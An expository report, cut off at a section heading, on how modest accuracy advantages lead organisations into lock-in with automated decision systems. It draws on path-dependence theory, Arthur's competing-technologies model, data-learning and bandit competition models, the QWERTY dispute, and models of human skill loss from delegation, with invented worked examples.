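# How moderate accuracy advantages compound into lock-in of automated decision systems

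## What lock-in means and how a small accuracy lead could cause it

Lock-in occurs when users keep a system because switching would be more expensive or difficult than staying, even if a better option exists. Economists used the idea in the 1980s to explain why some standards, such as the typewriter keyboard, seem to stay in use after the reasons for choosing them have gone. It also applies to automated decision systems, which replace a person's judgement by making a decision or recommending one that people usually follow. Insurers use them to sort claims, banks to grade loan applications and hospitals to read scans. An organisation may adopt a system that is only slightly better than the people it replaces, or than a rival system. Even that slight lead could prompt changes that make the system hard to remove after the lead has gone.

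### An office with a three-point lead

In an invented example, an insurance office decides 10,000 claims a year, and its clerks get 85% of them right. A supplier offers software that gets 88% right on the same claims. The software's accuracy advantage is three percentage points, which means 300 fewer errors a year. The office buys the software, and from then on the clerks just approve its recommendations.

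If the software is better on average, and nobody can tell beforehand which claims it will get wrong, an office will make the fewest errors this year by giving it every claim. A three-point lead in accuracy is therefore enough for the software to handle all the claims and the clerks none. Much of the argument depends on this step, and an office can avoid it, for instance by splitting the claims between the software and the clerks or by having clerks decide before they see the software's recommendation.

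Once the system decides the claims, the clerks experience skill loss, a decline in their unaided performance because they no longer get the practice that maintained it. The office also loses institutional knowledge, the knowledge of how to do the task that is held in its people and routines, much of it unwritten. Levitt and March (1988) point out in *Organizational Learning* that routines can survive considerable staff turnover. That helps only while somebody still carries them out, and a clerk who joins in the fourth year has no colleague to watch deciding a claim.

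Meanwhile, each claim adds a recommendation to the software's records, perhaps a clerk's correction, and sometimes an appeal that reveals the right answer. The supplier can train its next version on these by-products of use, called data exhaust, while a rival supplier cannot. If the improvement also makes the software more attractive to the next office, adoption has increasing returns, meaning that a system becomes more valuable to the next adopter as more adopt it. The economist W. Brian Arthur built his well-known model of competing technologies on that assumption.

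Other work then comes to depend on the software. The payments department takes its output in the supplier's format, and the office promises customers an answer in two days instead of two weeks. Railways show how strong such dependence can be. The economic historian Puffert recounts in an encyclopedia article that the most common track gauge comes from horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle. None of the early equipment remains in use, but the gauge has lasted because each new rail or wheel has to fit the equipment already in place.

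Now suppose that after five years the mix of claims changes and the software's accuracy falls to 84 percent. The clerks of the first year would have managed 85 percent on the new mix. The present clerks, working unaided, manage 78 percent, and with full practice they would improve steadily to 85 percent over two years. During those two years the office would make about 500 more errors than if it had kept the software, and afterwards it would make 100 fewer a year. Making up for the extra errors would take five more years, not counting the cost of training or of a new link to payments. Keeping the software is therefore a defensible choice, although the advantage that justified buying it has gone.

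Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2020), in *On the Theory of Organizational Path Dependence*, divide histories like this one into a period when the choice is still reversible, a period when repetition brings growing benefits and narrows the options, and lock-in. They use a separate term, rationality shift, for the change in circumstances that turns a beneficial pattern into a harmful one. In the office, lock-in came well before the shift, and nobody had reason to notice it because it did no harm for years.

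A large difference in accuracy between the options would have ended the lock-in. Levitt and March describe a "competency trap", in which good results with an inferior procedure lead an organisation to gain experience with it, so the organisation never gains enough experience with a better procedure to make it worth using. They add that the existing procedure is unlikely to last if the alternative has substantially more potential. If a rival had offered the office 97 correct decisions in 100, the office would probably have switched whatever the cost. The theory that adoption leads step by step to costly exit therefore applies mostly to moderate differences.

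### Leaving a supplier and leaving automation

The office could leave in two directions, to another supplier's software or back to its clerks, and the costs have little in common.

Lock-in to a supplier is difficulty in replacing one automated system with another. It comes from switching costs, which are the one-time costs of data transfer, retraining, recertification and lost output. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, traces these to any investment that a buyer makes in one seller and would have to repeat for the next, such as learning a software package. Switching costs favor the incumbent, the system or supplier already in use. According to Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, lock-in hinders customers from switching when another supplier becomes more efficient, and it gives the seller market power over them.

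AI adds some newer forms of lock-in. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) distinguishes dependence on a software platform, on an infrastructure provider, and on particular AI models for producing software. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) examines the personal history that a user builds up with one AI system and would have to teach to another. It proposes that leading firms gain from this, but gain less where users can take their histories with them.

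Lock-in to automation means that an automated decision is hard to return to people. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, treats the loss of skill as a switching cost that users face when they stop using AI, and that grows the longer they have used it. Buyers therefore won't see it in the price when they adopt the system. *AI Debris* (2026) warns that organisations that remove AI systems often expect their old capabilities to return by themselves, when they may lack skilled staff and confidence in human decisions. An accounting firm's use of software eroded one of its skills in much this way.

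Lock-in to a supplier and lock-in to automation can occur separately. Even if the office could change suppliers over a weekend, it would be no closer to deciding claims by hand, and the ease of switching might remove its last reason to keep the clerks in practice. Contract renewals, migration bills and market shares help show whether an organisation is locked in to a supplier, but assessing lock-in to automation requires measuring how well people perform without any system, which few organisations have a reason to do.

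### Three degrees of path dependence

An outcome is path dependent when it depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present costs and merits. Path dependence is not always harmful. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995) sorts it into three degrees according to the loss involved, and these degrees are useful for testing any claim of lock-in.

First-degree path dependence involves no loss. Suppose the software stays at 88 or improves. The clerks could no longer take over, so the office's past choice does constrain it, but nobody would want them to take over. Liebowitz and Margolis regard such cases as commonplace. Another is a firm that keeps an old machine because running it costs less than the full cost of a new one.

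In second-degree path dependence, the loss is visible only in hindsight. For example, the mix of claims changes, which nobody could have foreseen, and the office regrets a decision that was right given the information it had.

Third-degree path dependence is a loss that somebody could have avoided by taking a better, feasible course they knew about. Suppose parliament had already passed the law that would change the claims. The manager could have left the clerks a tenth of the work to decide unaided, which would have caused 30 extra errors a year, or 150 over five years. If that much practice had kept their accuracy at 85, the office could have gone back to them as soon as the claims changed and made up for the 150 errors within eighteen months. If the manager knew all this and still declined, perhaps because head office counts only this year's errors, the loss would be third-degree.

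Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that markets often lock in an inferior product when someone knows of a better one and could profit from that knowledge. The owner of the better product can sell it below cost to the first customers and earn the money back from later ones, so an inferior rival should not hold its position for long. This argument seems stronger for lock-in to a supplier than for lock-in to automation. A competing software firm has a strong incentive to subsidise the office's move to its product. No comparable firm owns the clerks' unaided skill, and the office is nearly the only party in a position to pay to maintain it.

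The British coal wagon is the closest to a documented third-degree case in Puffert's survey. Small, antiquated wagons stayed on British railways until the mid-twentieth century. Puffert reports the historian Scott's estimate that modern wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 percent and earned society a return of about 24 percent. But collieries and others owned many of the wagons, the law required the railways to carry them or pay compensation, and little of the saving would have come until most of the old wagons were gone. They disappeared after the state nationalised coal and the railways. Puffert still hesitates to call the case third-degree, because Scott did not ask whether the gain would have covered the cost of changing the law earlier.

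Paul David, whose 1985 article on the QWERTY keyboard started much of this debate, thinks the scheme is misconceived. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, David (2000) asks why rational people would ever stay in a situation if all of them would gain by leaving, even after paying every cost of leaving. Serious lock-in hardly exists under that definition, and he suspects that the definition itself produces this result. He uses "lock-in" to mean that a system has entered a region, good or bad, that it cannot escape without some outside shock. He also points out that the costs that make leaving unprofitable today may have been avoidable at the start, which matters a good deal for the invented office.

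Judging the first-year and fifth-year decisions separately answers that objection. The manager is right to keep the software in the fifth year, but the office may still have suffered an avoidable loss, because in the first year it may have had a cheap way to make sure it could stop using the software later.

### Systems that stay because they are better

Long use alone is weak evidence of lock-in. A system may stay in use because it is still the best one available. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) models such a case, assuming that switching costs are negligible and that the risk-adjusted cost of human work stays fixed. Once an AI agent's risk-adjusted cost falls below a person's, the cheapest allocation never returns the task to the person. This result is titled "Irreversibility of Automation", but it is not lock-in in the sense used here, because people could take the task back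 at any time for almost nothing and simply have no reason to.

Real histories often fit both accounts. VHS video recorders beat Sony's Betamax and held the market for years. Liebowitz and Margolis credit the larger cassette, which gave VHS a longer playing time at every stage (four hours when Beta reached two, eight when Beta reached five). Puffert cites other research in which manufacturers and distributors backed VHS because they saw others backing it. Both explanations may be true, and market shares over time would look much the same either way.

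In *Testing for path dependence in economic history publications*, Fourie followed 1,262 journal articles and found that one with twice the citations of another two years after publication ends up with roughly 72 percent more in the long run. This persistence could mean that early attention attracts more attention, or only that good articles are good from the start. Author and article characteristics explained about a fifth of the variation in early citations, and the unexplained part predicted later citations almost as strongly as the explained part. Because the unexplained part may still include unmeasured quality, Fourie concludes only that quality alone is an unlikely explanation.

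For decision systems, a more telling comparison would be between established organisations and new ones. If offices opening this year choose a different system or human clerks, while older offices in the same line of work keep the system they have, the difficulty of switching is a likely reason. If new and old offices make the same choice, the older offices may be keeping the system because it is good.

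### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical models show that certain assumptions are enough to produce lock-in. In Lambiotte's model, a temporary rise in the benefit of AI can leave a population relying on it after the benefit has returned to its old level. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, likewise finds that lost capacity can persist after people stop using AI, but the paper's central result reverses if AI complements people's own exploration instead of substituting for it. Observation is needed to determine which assumption fits a given workplace.

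Experiments can isolate a cause because the researcher decides who gets the machine and when to take it away. But they are usually short, and a skill learned in an hour in a laboratory may decay differently from one learned over ten years. Records of deployed systems cover long periods and involve real stakes, but they are subject to Fourie's difficulty. They become more informative when something unrelated to merit, such as an outage or a supplier's bankruptcy, forces some users off a system and leaves others on it.

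Case studies show the order of events and what leaving actually cost. Sydow and colleagues report that historical case analysis is the most common method in work that cites their theory. But each history happens only once, which makes some questions hard to settle. In the keyboard dispute, David repeated a claim that typists who retrained on the rival Dvorak layout recovered the cost within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at two to six percent at most, and the ergonomist Donald Norman estimates it at about ten percent. More detail about the 1880s can't settle the size of that advantage. Durand and Vergne (2010), in *The missing link between the theory and empirics of path dependence*, therefore want researchers to use simulations, experiments and counterfactual studies. *Breaking New Paths* recommends combining methods because no single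 one captures both how a path begins and how it persists.

Surveys record how dependent managers and workers believe they are on an automated system. They can show whether anyone has considered giving it up, but they are a poor guide to how hard that would be, because a clerk who has not decided a claim alone for five years cannot reliably say how well she would do it.

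## Models of adoption when use improves the system

The insurance office in the earlier example chose its software alone, but a supplier sells the same program to many offices, so increasing returns to adoption can shape a whole market. Economists have modelled such markets since the early 1980s, partly to find out when a worse system can shut out a better one.

### Arthur's two types of adopter

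W. Brian Arthur set out his model in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Four leading journals rejected it over six years, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, before the *Economic Journal* published a version of it as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

In the model, technologies A and B compete to replace an outdated one. Adopters arrive one at a time, in random order, each at the moment when the old equipment wears out. They cannot wait, and they keep whatever they choose. Half of them belong to a type called R, which has a natural preference for A, and half to a type called S, which prefers B. An adopter's payoff has a fixed part, which depends on type, and a part that grows with the number of earlier adopters of the same technology:

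| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| R adopter | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| S adopter | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adopters, and r and s are the gains from each one. Arthur assumes that payoffs rise mainly because engineers improve a technology as they gain experience with it in service. Supersonic aircraft, for instance, improved quickly once they were flying.

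At first every R adopter chooses A and every S adopter chooses B. If a run of R adopters happens to come early, A's lead makes it more attractive to everyone, including S adopters. Once the lead exceeds (b_S − a_S)/s, S adopters choose A too, so the lead can only grow. Likewise, if B's lead exceeds (a_R − b_R)/r, R adopters choose B too.

Between those two limits, A's lead rises or falls by one with equal probability each time somebody arrives, so it follows a random walk. The limits are called absorbing barriers because the walk never comes back after crossing one. The walk is certain to reach a barrier eventually, so an observer who knows all the payoffs can predict that one technology will take the whole market, but not which one.

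The outcome depends on who happened to arrive early. Arthur uses "small events" to mean whatever determines the order of arrival and is unknown to the observer, such as whose old machine breaks down first. The effects of these events fade when payoffs fall with adoption. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes costlier as the good dam sites run out, so a technology that gets ahead becomes less attractive and the market drifts back towards an even split. This correction does not happen when payoffs rise with adoption.

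### A worked example with a moderate advantage

This example applies Arthur's rules to figures invented for this report. Offices choose between two claims programs, A and B. On a scale that combines accuracy and convenience, A suits offices that mostly handle motor claims better by 2 points, and B suits offices that mostly handle household claims better by 2 points. A is also better made, which adds 0.5 points to its value for every office. Motor offices therefore start with a 2.5-point preference for A, and household offices with a 1.5-point preference for B. Each adoption adds 0.1 points to a program's value for the next office.

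A household office gives up B once A's lead is worth more than 1.5 points, which takes a lead of about 15 offices. A motor office gives up A once B leads by about 25. The chance that a random walk starting at zero reaches one barrier first equals the distance to the other barrier divided by the distance between the two. Program A therefore wins with probability 25/40, or 62.5 percent, and the worse program takes the whole market in the other 37.5 percent of cases. An office is indifferent at a lead of exactly 15 or 25, so *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* sets the barriers one step further out, which lowers A's chance to 61.9 percent.

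If g is the difference in taste (2 points here) and d is the advantage that A has for everyone (0.5 here), A's chance of winning is (g + d)/(2g). The average number of adoptions before lock-in is the product of the distances from the starting point to lock-in on A and to lock-in on B.

| A's advantage for everyone (d) | Lead at which A locks in | Lead at which B locks in | Chance that A wins | Average adoptions before lock-in |
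|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 400 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 25 | 62.5% | 375 |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 75% | 300 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 35 | 87.5% | 175 |
| Over 2 | at once | never | 100% | none |

The gain per adoption affects how soon lock-in comes, but not A's chance. Doubling the gain to 0.2 halves both distances, so lock-in comes about four times sooner. The better program is more likely to win when its advantage is large compared with the disagreement among its customers.

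Each adoption moves A's chance by 2.5 percentage points, so early luck can make the worse program the favourite. If eight of the first ten offices happen to be household offices, B leads by six and A's chance drops to 47.5 percent.

The mix of customers can matter more than luck. If 45 percent of arriving offices are motor offices and 55 percent are household offices, Program A is still the better choice on average, by 0.3 points, but its chance of winning is about 5 percent by the standard formula for a biased random walk. With the shares reversed, its chance is above 99 percent. Historical accident decides the outcome mainly when the two groups are close to equal in size, or when each adoption adds so much that a few early customers can determine the winner. If each adoption were worth 0.5 points, A would win 43 percent of the time even with only 45 percent of offices favoring it.

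Subsidizing the better program costs far less at the start. Suppose a regulator pays each office just enough to choose A. If it begins with the first office, it pays about 6 points in total on average, because only household offices need payment and none of them do after fifteen adoptions. If it waits until B leads by 100 offices, it pays about 475 points, because it has to pay offices of both kinds until B's lead falls to 25, and household offices for some time after that. Arthur concludes more generally that a small subsidy to a technology that has fallen behind does nothing, a large one moves the whole market to it, and timing matters most.

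Arthur's paper also describes a technology that suits the conditions in which people first adopt it, after which the conditions change. Arthur thinks this case is the most common in practice, and it is the most relevant to a lead that later disappears. In the example, if only motor offices buy at first and only household offices buy afterwards, sixteen early purchases of A are enough to lock it in. They make A worth an extra 1.6 points to the first household office, which outweighs that office's 1.5-point preference for B, and every later office also chooses A. Each household office would have been 1.5 points better off with B if B had been adopted as widely.

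Arthur illustrates a temporary lead with the gasoline car. Gasoline seems to have pulled ahead of steam between 1896 and 1898, when one or two gasoline designs were better for a while and large makers such as Ransom Olds switched to it. Arthur cites a 1970 NASA study which concluded that a steam car could weigh about the same as a conventional one and cost no more in fuel. The study compared a mature engine with a possible design, so it doesn't show whether decades of work on steam would have produced the better car.

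### When the better system wins anyway

If A's advantage for everyone exceeds the difference in taste, even household offices prefer A from the beginning, and B never gains a customer. The better program also always wins when all adopters are alike, because the first one picks it, which makes it more attractive to the second, and so on. Chance can affect which program wins only if adopters initially prefer different programs.

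The result for identical adopters has one important exception, when the two technologies improve at different rates. In a second set of payoffs from Arthur's 1989 article, which Puffert reproduces, technology A gives its first adopter 10 points and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while B starts at 4 and gains 0.3. Everybody chooses A, since nobody wants to be the first user of B. Yet if everyone had chosen B, it would have matched an equally adopted A after 30 adoptions, and after 90 it would have given 31 points to A's 19. A claims program that is somewhat more accurate today can likewise shut out one that starts out worse but would improve faster with use.

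Liebowitz and Margolis applied their argument about early discounts to these payoffs, and the arithmetic supports it, within limits. The owner of B would have to give the first twenty adopters discounts totaling 63 points, and could recover all of that by the forty-first adopter. But the owner must know in advance how fast B will improve. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in his foreword to Arthur's collected papers that the model applies when people's expectations are based on limited information. The technologies in Arthur's model also have no owners to offer discounts.

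Lock-in also requires gains from adoption to last long enough. Arthur notes that when the benefits of experience run out, both technologies can keep a share of the market. In the claims example, if adoption could add at most 1 point to either program, household offices would have no reason to give up their 1.5-point preference for B. Whether a decision system locks in its market therefore depends partly on how soon further records stop improving it.

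### Learning from customers' data

*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) adds owners and prices, and makes data the source of improvement. In its model, two firms with the same costs sell rival products over infinitely many periods and set new prices in each. A product's value to a user is its basic quality plus a learning term, which rises with the firm's data up to a ceiling. Everyone has full information, including about how fast each product will improve.

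In the first version, the firms learn across users, so data from any customer improve the product for all customers. Google Maps predicts traffic this way. The firm that wins the first period then wins every later one, because only the winner gains data.

Hagiu and Wright prove, however, that the first winner is the firm that would create more value by serving everyone from now on, with later value discounted, and this need not be the firm with the most data. In an invented example, data add 3 points to the incumbent's product and can add no more. An entrant has the same basic quality and no data, and its learning would add nothing in the first year, 2 points in the second and 4 points from the third year on. To win customers, it has to sell 3 points below cost in the first year and 1 point below cost in the second, and from then on it can charge 1 point above cost. If a point next year is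 worth 0.9 of a point now, this plan has a present value of 4.2 points, and the entrant takes the market at once. If a point next year is worth only 0.7, the plan loses about 2 points and the incumbent stays.

This makes the baseline outcome efficient, in that no other choice of firm would create more total value. Users look only at today's quality and price, but each firm cuts its price by as much as future customers are worth to it, so the firm with more to offer in the long run can outbid the other. This result formalizes Liebowitz and Margolis's argument about discounts and shows that the argument requires the entrant to be able to afford its early losses and both firms to know the learning curves.

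The market must also have no known end, and firms must be able to set prices. If the last period is known and both firms learn along the same flattening curve, an incumbent with more data wins too often. If the price is zero in every period, as in web search, users compare only the current products. The entrant in the invented case would then never get started, and users would keep a 3-point product when a 4-point one was attainable.

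In the second version the firms learn within each user, as a Nest thermostat does when it adapts to one household. The value of a product to a person then depends on how often that person has used it, so users lose more by leaving with every period of use. The same firm wins as before, and the outcome is again efficient, this time even at a price of zero, because users weigh their own future gains. The winner earns less than it does with learning across users, because users know that each purchase from the winner weakens the rival's next offer to them, and the winner has to compensate them for that.

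A supplier whose program improves using claims from all offices is in a more profitable position than one whose program adapts to each office separately, although the second supplier's customers may feel more tied to it.

An efficient outcome in this model is not necessarily a good deal for users, because price competition leaves them only as much value as the losing firm could have offered. As the winner pulls ahead, the loser has less hope of catching up and offers smaller discounts, so users can be worse off even as the product they use improves. Requiring the incumbent to share its data would help users once the data arrived, but an entrant that expected the data would have less reason to discount in the meantime. Hagiu and Wright find that when both firms have the same learning curve and the incumbent has already reached its ceiling, sharing helps users if the entrant's basic quality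 is behind or only slightly ahead, and harms them if it is moderately ahead. An entrant with a large enough lead wins without the data, so sharing makes no difference.

### When users' expectations favor the incumbent

In the baseline model, users can choose a product without predicting what others will do. Predictions matter when a cloud product improves while people are using it, or when people pay once and keep a product for years, because its value to them then depends on how many others join. They also matter when a product learns both from all its users and from each individual, even if it is free and people can switch at any time. Personal learning makes switching back and forth unattractive, so each user wants to start with the product that others will choose.

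The efficiency result no longer holds if people expect everyone else to choose the incumbent. When products improve during use, users treat the entrant as if it were permanently one period of learning behind, so the incumbent wins some contests that the entrant should have won. Provided that the entrant's learning slows as data accumulate, the distortion is larger the further the entrant is from its learning ceiling, which particularly hurts newcomers.

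Hagiu and Wright's formula for free products gives the quality advantage a product needs to win when everyone expects its rival to win. Suppose neither product has data yet, learning from all users is worth 2 points, learning from each user is worth 1 point, and next period's value is multiplied by 0.9. The product expected to lose must then be 0.9 points better in basic quality to win for certain. If it is only 0.5 points better, like program A in the earlier example, it loses. If either kind of learning is absent, any quality advantage is enough.

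The 1989 version of Arthur's article reaches a compatible conclusion, that rational expectations about other people's choices can make lock-in more likely. How users form such expectations and how valuable extra data is are both empirical questions. On the value of data, Hagiu and Wright cite evidence from search engines.

### Data and reputation as separate advantages

Firms in Hagiu and Wright's model improve automatically as they sell. In reality, a firm has to experiment to learn what works, and its experiments can annoy customers. Aridor, Mansour and colleagues study this in *Competing Bandits* (2020) using the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a player faces several slot machines with unknown odds and must divide plays between testing them and using the one that has paid best so far.

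In the simulations, two firms face the same ten actions, each with a fixed but unknown chance of satisfying a user. Two thousand users arrive one by one, and each goes to the firm with the higher reputation score, which is the average result for that firm's last 100 users. A firm sees only its own users' results. A "greedy" firm always takes the action that looks best so far. A more advanced method, Thompson sampling, makes random draws from its current estimates and takes the action with the highest draw, so it keeps testing actions that might turn out well. Without competition, Thompson sampling gives better results in the long run.

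Thompson sampling often loses under competition. In one set of problems, where many actions are either very good or very bad, the researchers gave each firm 20 free users before the contest began. The Thompson-sampling firm ended with 31 percent of the market against a greedy rival. With 250 free users each, it got 72 percent. In the contest with 20 free users, the firms typically stopped trading customers by about the 68th of the 2,000 users on average, and one firm got everyone after that. The researchers call this a death spiral, in which the firm that falls behind has fewer users to learn from and so falls further behind. But in another set of problems, with one good action among nine mediocre ones, Thompson sampling won 68 percent of the market after only 20 free users.

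The researchers then gave one firm a head start of 200 users. A head start gives a firm both better data and a more established reputation, so they ran two more experiments to separate these effects. In one, the incumbent kept its data but the early results did not count towards its reputation score. In the other, it kept the score but its algorithm lost the data. The table shows the entrant's share of the users who arrived after it did, for the same set of problems with very good and very bad actions.

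| Incumbent's method | Entrant's method | Incumbent keeps both | Reputation only | Data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Thompson sampling | Greedy | 12% | 34% | 15% |
| Thompson sampling | Thompson sampling | 0.3% | 2% | 1% |

Two firms with the same method and no head start would each expect half the market, so the incumbent's advantage in either data or reputation is enough to take a large share from the entrant. The two advantages matter about equally for a greedy incumbent. For an incumbent that uses Thompson sampling, data matter more than reputation, and Aridor and colleagues suggest that this is because its testing produced better data from the same number of users. How much an incumbent's data protect it depends on both how much it has and what it tried while collecting them.

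The head start that made the incumbent hard to dislodge also improved service. An incumbent with no rival yet can experiment without losing users, so it has an incentive to adopt the better method. Users as a whole did better than when both firms entered together.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that users leave a firm over the smallest difference in score. When one user in ten chose at random instead, the lower-scoring firm always had some customers to learn from. After 10,000 users, the firm using Thompson sampling held 76 percent of the market against the greedy firm, compared with 30 percent when every user followed the scores. A few customers who ignore the scores, or whom a regulator or large buyer deliberately sends elsewhere, may be enough for the better method to win. The simulations also leave out prices. A firm that could pay its early users to put up with its experiments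 might avoid the spiral.

### The dispute over the QWERTY keyboard

The typewriter keyboard made these models famous, and economists have argued over it for forty years. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) begins with Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a patent on a writing machine in 1867. Its typebars jammed when a typist struck them in quick succession, and Sholes rearranged the keys to reduce the jams. The gun maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873. At the start of the 1880s the United States had little more than 5,000 of these machines, and rival designs without typebars were appearing. Some used the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row, DHIATENSOR, can spell over 70 percent of English words. Between 1895 and 1905, though, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option.

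David attributes QWERTY's dominance to touch typing, which arrived late in the 1880s and which its teachers adapted to Remington's keyboard from the start. Each office that bought a QWERTY machine made QWERTY training more useful, and each newly trained typist made a QWERTY machine more useful to an office. Employers had little reason to pay for different training, since a typist could take the skill to another firm. Changing a keyboard became cheaper for manufacturers, while retraining remained expensive for typists, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. David compares the process to drawing colored balls from an urn and adding another ball of the color drawn each time. If the feedback is strong enough, one color eventually makes up nearly all the balls, and the early draws have the most influence on which color it is. He concludes that competition drove the industry to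 standardize too early on "the wrong system".

Liebowitz and Margolis questioned both the size of Dvorak's advantage and whether QWERTY had won by accident. They called the experiments behind the most dramatic claims for Dvorak dubious and concluded that retraining a QWERTY typist would never pay. They also noted that typists on other keyboards won well-known speed contests, that manufacturers competed hard on features, and that a maker with a better layout could have trained typists for the offices that bought its machines. They reasoned that if manufacturers still moved to QWERTY, it was probably because it worked as well as any other layout.

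Puffert accepts that changing keyboards now would cost more than it gained, and doubts that David ever meant to claim otherwise. But Puffert finds Liebowitz and Margolis's criticism of David's account of QWERTY's origins incomplete. They disputed popular stories in which a single typing contest established QWERTY's reputation, but David had given that contest only a small role, as proof that touch typing worked. They also did not show that manufacturers offered training in the years when QWERTY became dominant, whereas David did show that independent schools taught QWERTY. The early history seems to depend on who taught the typists, which neither side has measured.

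Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, argue that QWERTY was a good solution to the problem it was meant to solve. On early machines, adjacent typebars were likely to jam when struck in succession. Kay counted how often typing Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, about 145,000 words, would require such strikes. The count was 146 with QWERTY and 2,358 with the Dvorak layout. The letters of James Densmore, Sholes's business partner, also show how easy it was to switch keyboards before touch typing existed. In November 1872 he wrote that he was already getting used to the new layout by the end of his second letter on it.

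Galbraith and Kay take their finding as evidence against path dependence and look for other reasons why the layout has lasted. The finding does weaken the idea that QWERTY won by luck against equal or better rivals. But QWERTY's advantage in preventing jams disappeared with typebars, and by then millions of people had learned the layout. This resembles Arthur's case of a technology that suits early conditions and stays after they change, like the claims program that sixteen motor offices bought first. The loss from keeping QWERTY is probably small on any of the ergonomists' estimates. The keyboard offers little support for the claim that markets commonly settle on something much worse, and laboratory tests by Hossain and Morgan, which Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) cites against David, found no example of it.

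## Models of skill loss when people delegate to a machine

A program's lead can also grow without the program improving, because the people who used to do the work get worse at it. Several research groups published mathematical models of this process in 2026. Most include the same loop, in which people hand over more work when the machine does it better than they do, and get worse at the work as they hand over more of it.

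### Two equations for skill and delegation

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a person who faces many similar tasks in each short period, delegates a share p of them to a machine, and gets feedback on all the results. The person's skill, θ, is the expected quality of their unaided work on a scale from 0 to 1. The machine's skill, θ_a, stays fixed. The loss on a piece of work is the square of its distance from perfect, so a skill of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25 and a skill of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.16.

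Skill grows with practice and decays with delegation:

dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ) · [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δ·p·θ]

The practice term, (1 − p)(1 − θ), is the share of tasks the person still does times their room for improvement. The disuse term, Δ·p·θ, is the strength of decay times the share of tasks they delegate times their current skill. The factor θ(1 − θ) keeps skill between 0 and 1 and slows change near both ends, so a person with almost no skill left relearns slowly.

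Delegation grows whenever the machine's results look better:

dp/dt = κ·p(1 − p) · [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θ_a)²]

The bracketed term is the person's own loss minus the machine's, and κ sets how quickly the person reacts to the difference. People in this model respond to the results they see and do not look ahead.

If a rule fixed the share p of tasks delegated, skill would settle at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp) from any starting point, where Δ is the decay strength. With Δ = 2, skill settles at 0.82 for someone who always delegates a tenth of the tasks and at 0.5 for someone who always delegates a third. Lock-in arises only when the share responds to results, because changing a fixed share would move skill up or down again.

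When it does, only two outcomes are stable: the person reaches full skill and delegates nothing, or loses all skill and delegates everything. A balance point lies between them, where the person is exactly as good as the machine and practice exactly offsets disuse, but it is unstable because any small disturbance grows. The person's delegated share at that point is (1 − θ_a)/(1 − θ_a + Δθ_a). The boundary between the two outcomes passes through the balance point, and the delegated share along it rises with skill, so a more skilled person can delegate more without eventually losing all skill.

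### A worked example with decay strength 2

Suppose that the machine and the person both have a skill of 0.5, so the person at first has no reason to change the share of tasks they delegate. Practice and disuse balance when that share is one third. If the person delegates 40 percent, the practice term is 0.30 and the disuse term is 0.40, so skill falls. The machine then looks better, the person delegates more, and skill falls faster, until the person delegates everything. If the person delegates 30 percent, the terms are 0.35 and 0.30, so skill rises above the machine's and the person takes back more and more of the work. Delegating more than a third of the tasks can therefore give the machine an accuracy advantage even if it had none at the start.

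If the same person uses a machine with a skill of 0.6, the balance point moves to a skill of 0.6 and a share of one quarter. Because the boundary rises with skill, a person of skill 0.5 can delegate at most a quarter without becoming dependent. Huang and Vishnoi's approximate formula puts the limit at about 17 percent when κ is 3. A person who delegates 30 percent would have recovered with the weaker machine but becomes dependent on the better one. The path below is a numerical solution of the equations for this person, with κ at 3. Time is in model units, which have no fixed length in weeks.

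| Time | Share delegated | Unaided skill | Average loss with the machine | Loss if the person had always worked alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 36% | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 43% | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 65% | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 92% | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.02 |

Delegating looks right at every stage. The machine's loss stays at 0.16 and the person's own never falls below about 0.25, so each round of feedback favors delegating more. The average loss fluctuates slightly, then falls towards 0.16, which is below the person's loss at the start. The harm appears only in the last column, which cannot be observed because it describes a hypothetical person who kept practising.

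A better machine makes more starting points end in dependence, for two reasons. The person needs a higher skill before the feedback favors their own work. Keeping that higher skill also takes a larger share of practice, because there is less left to learn and more to lose. A person as good as the machine can delegate up to 11 percent of tasks without losing skill if both have a skill of 0.8, but only about 5 percent if both have 0.9.

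The gain from delegating can also last longer when the machine is better. Huang and Vishnoi prove that any such gain ends, at the latest, when the same person working alone would have overtaken the machine. A person who starts with a skill of 0.5 and works alone would overtake a machine with a skill of 0.6 after 0.9 units of time, and one with a skill of 0.9 after 10.2 units.

Small changes to the feedback can move the boundary a long way. Huang and Vishnoi consider adding a cost to each delegated task, for instance through a training goal that rewards unaided work. In the example, a cost of 0.09 raises the better machine's apparent loss from 0.16 to 0.25, the same as the weaker machine's. The person can then delegate up to a third of the tasks, as with the weaker machine. Overconfidence in the machine lowers the boundary. If the person believes that a machine of skill 0.5 has a skill of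 0.6, the boundary drops just as if the belief were true.

### Why a manager who foresees the loss may still adopt

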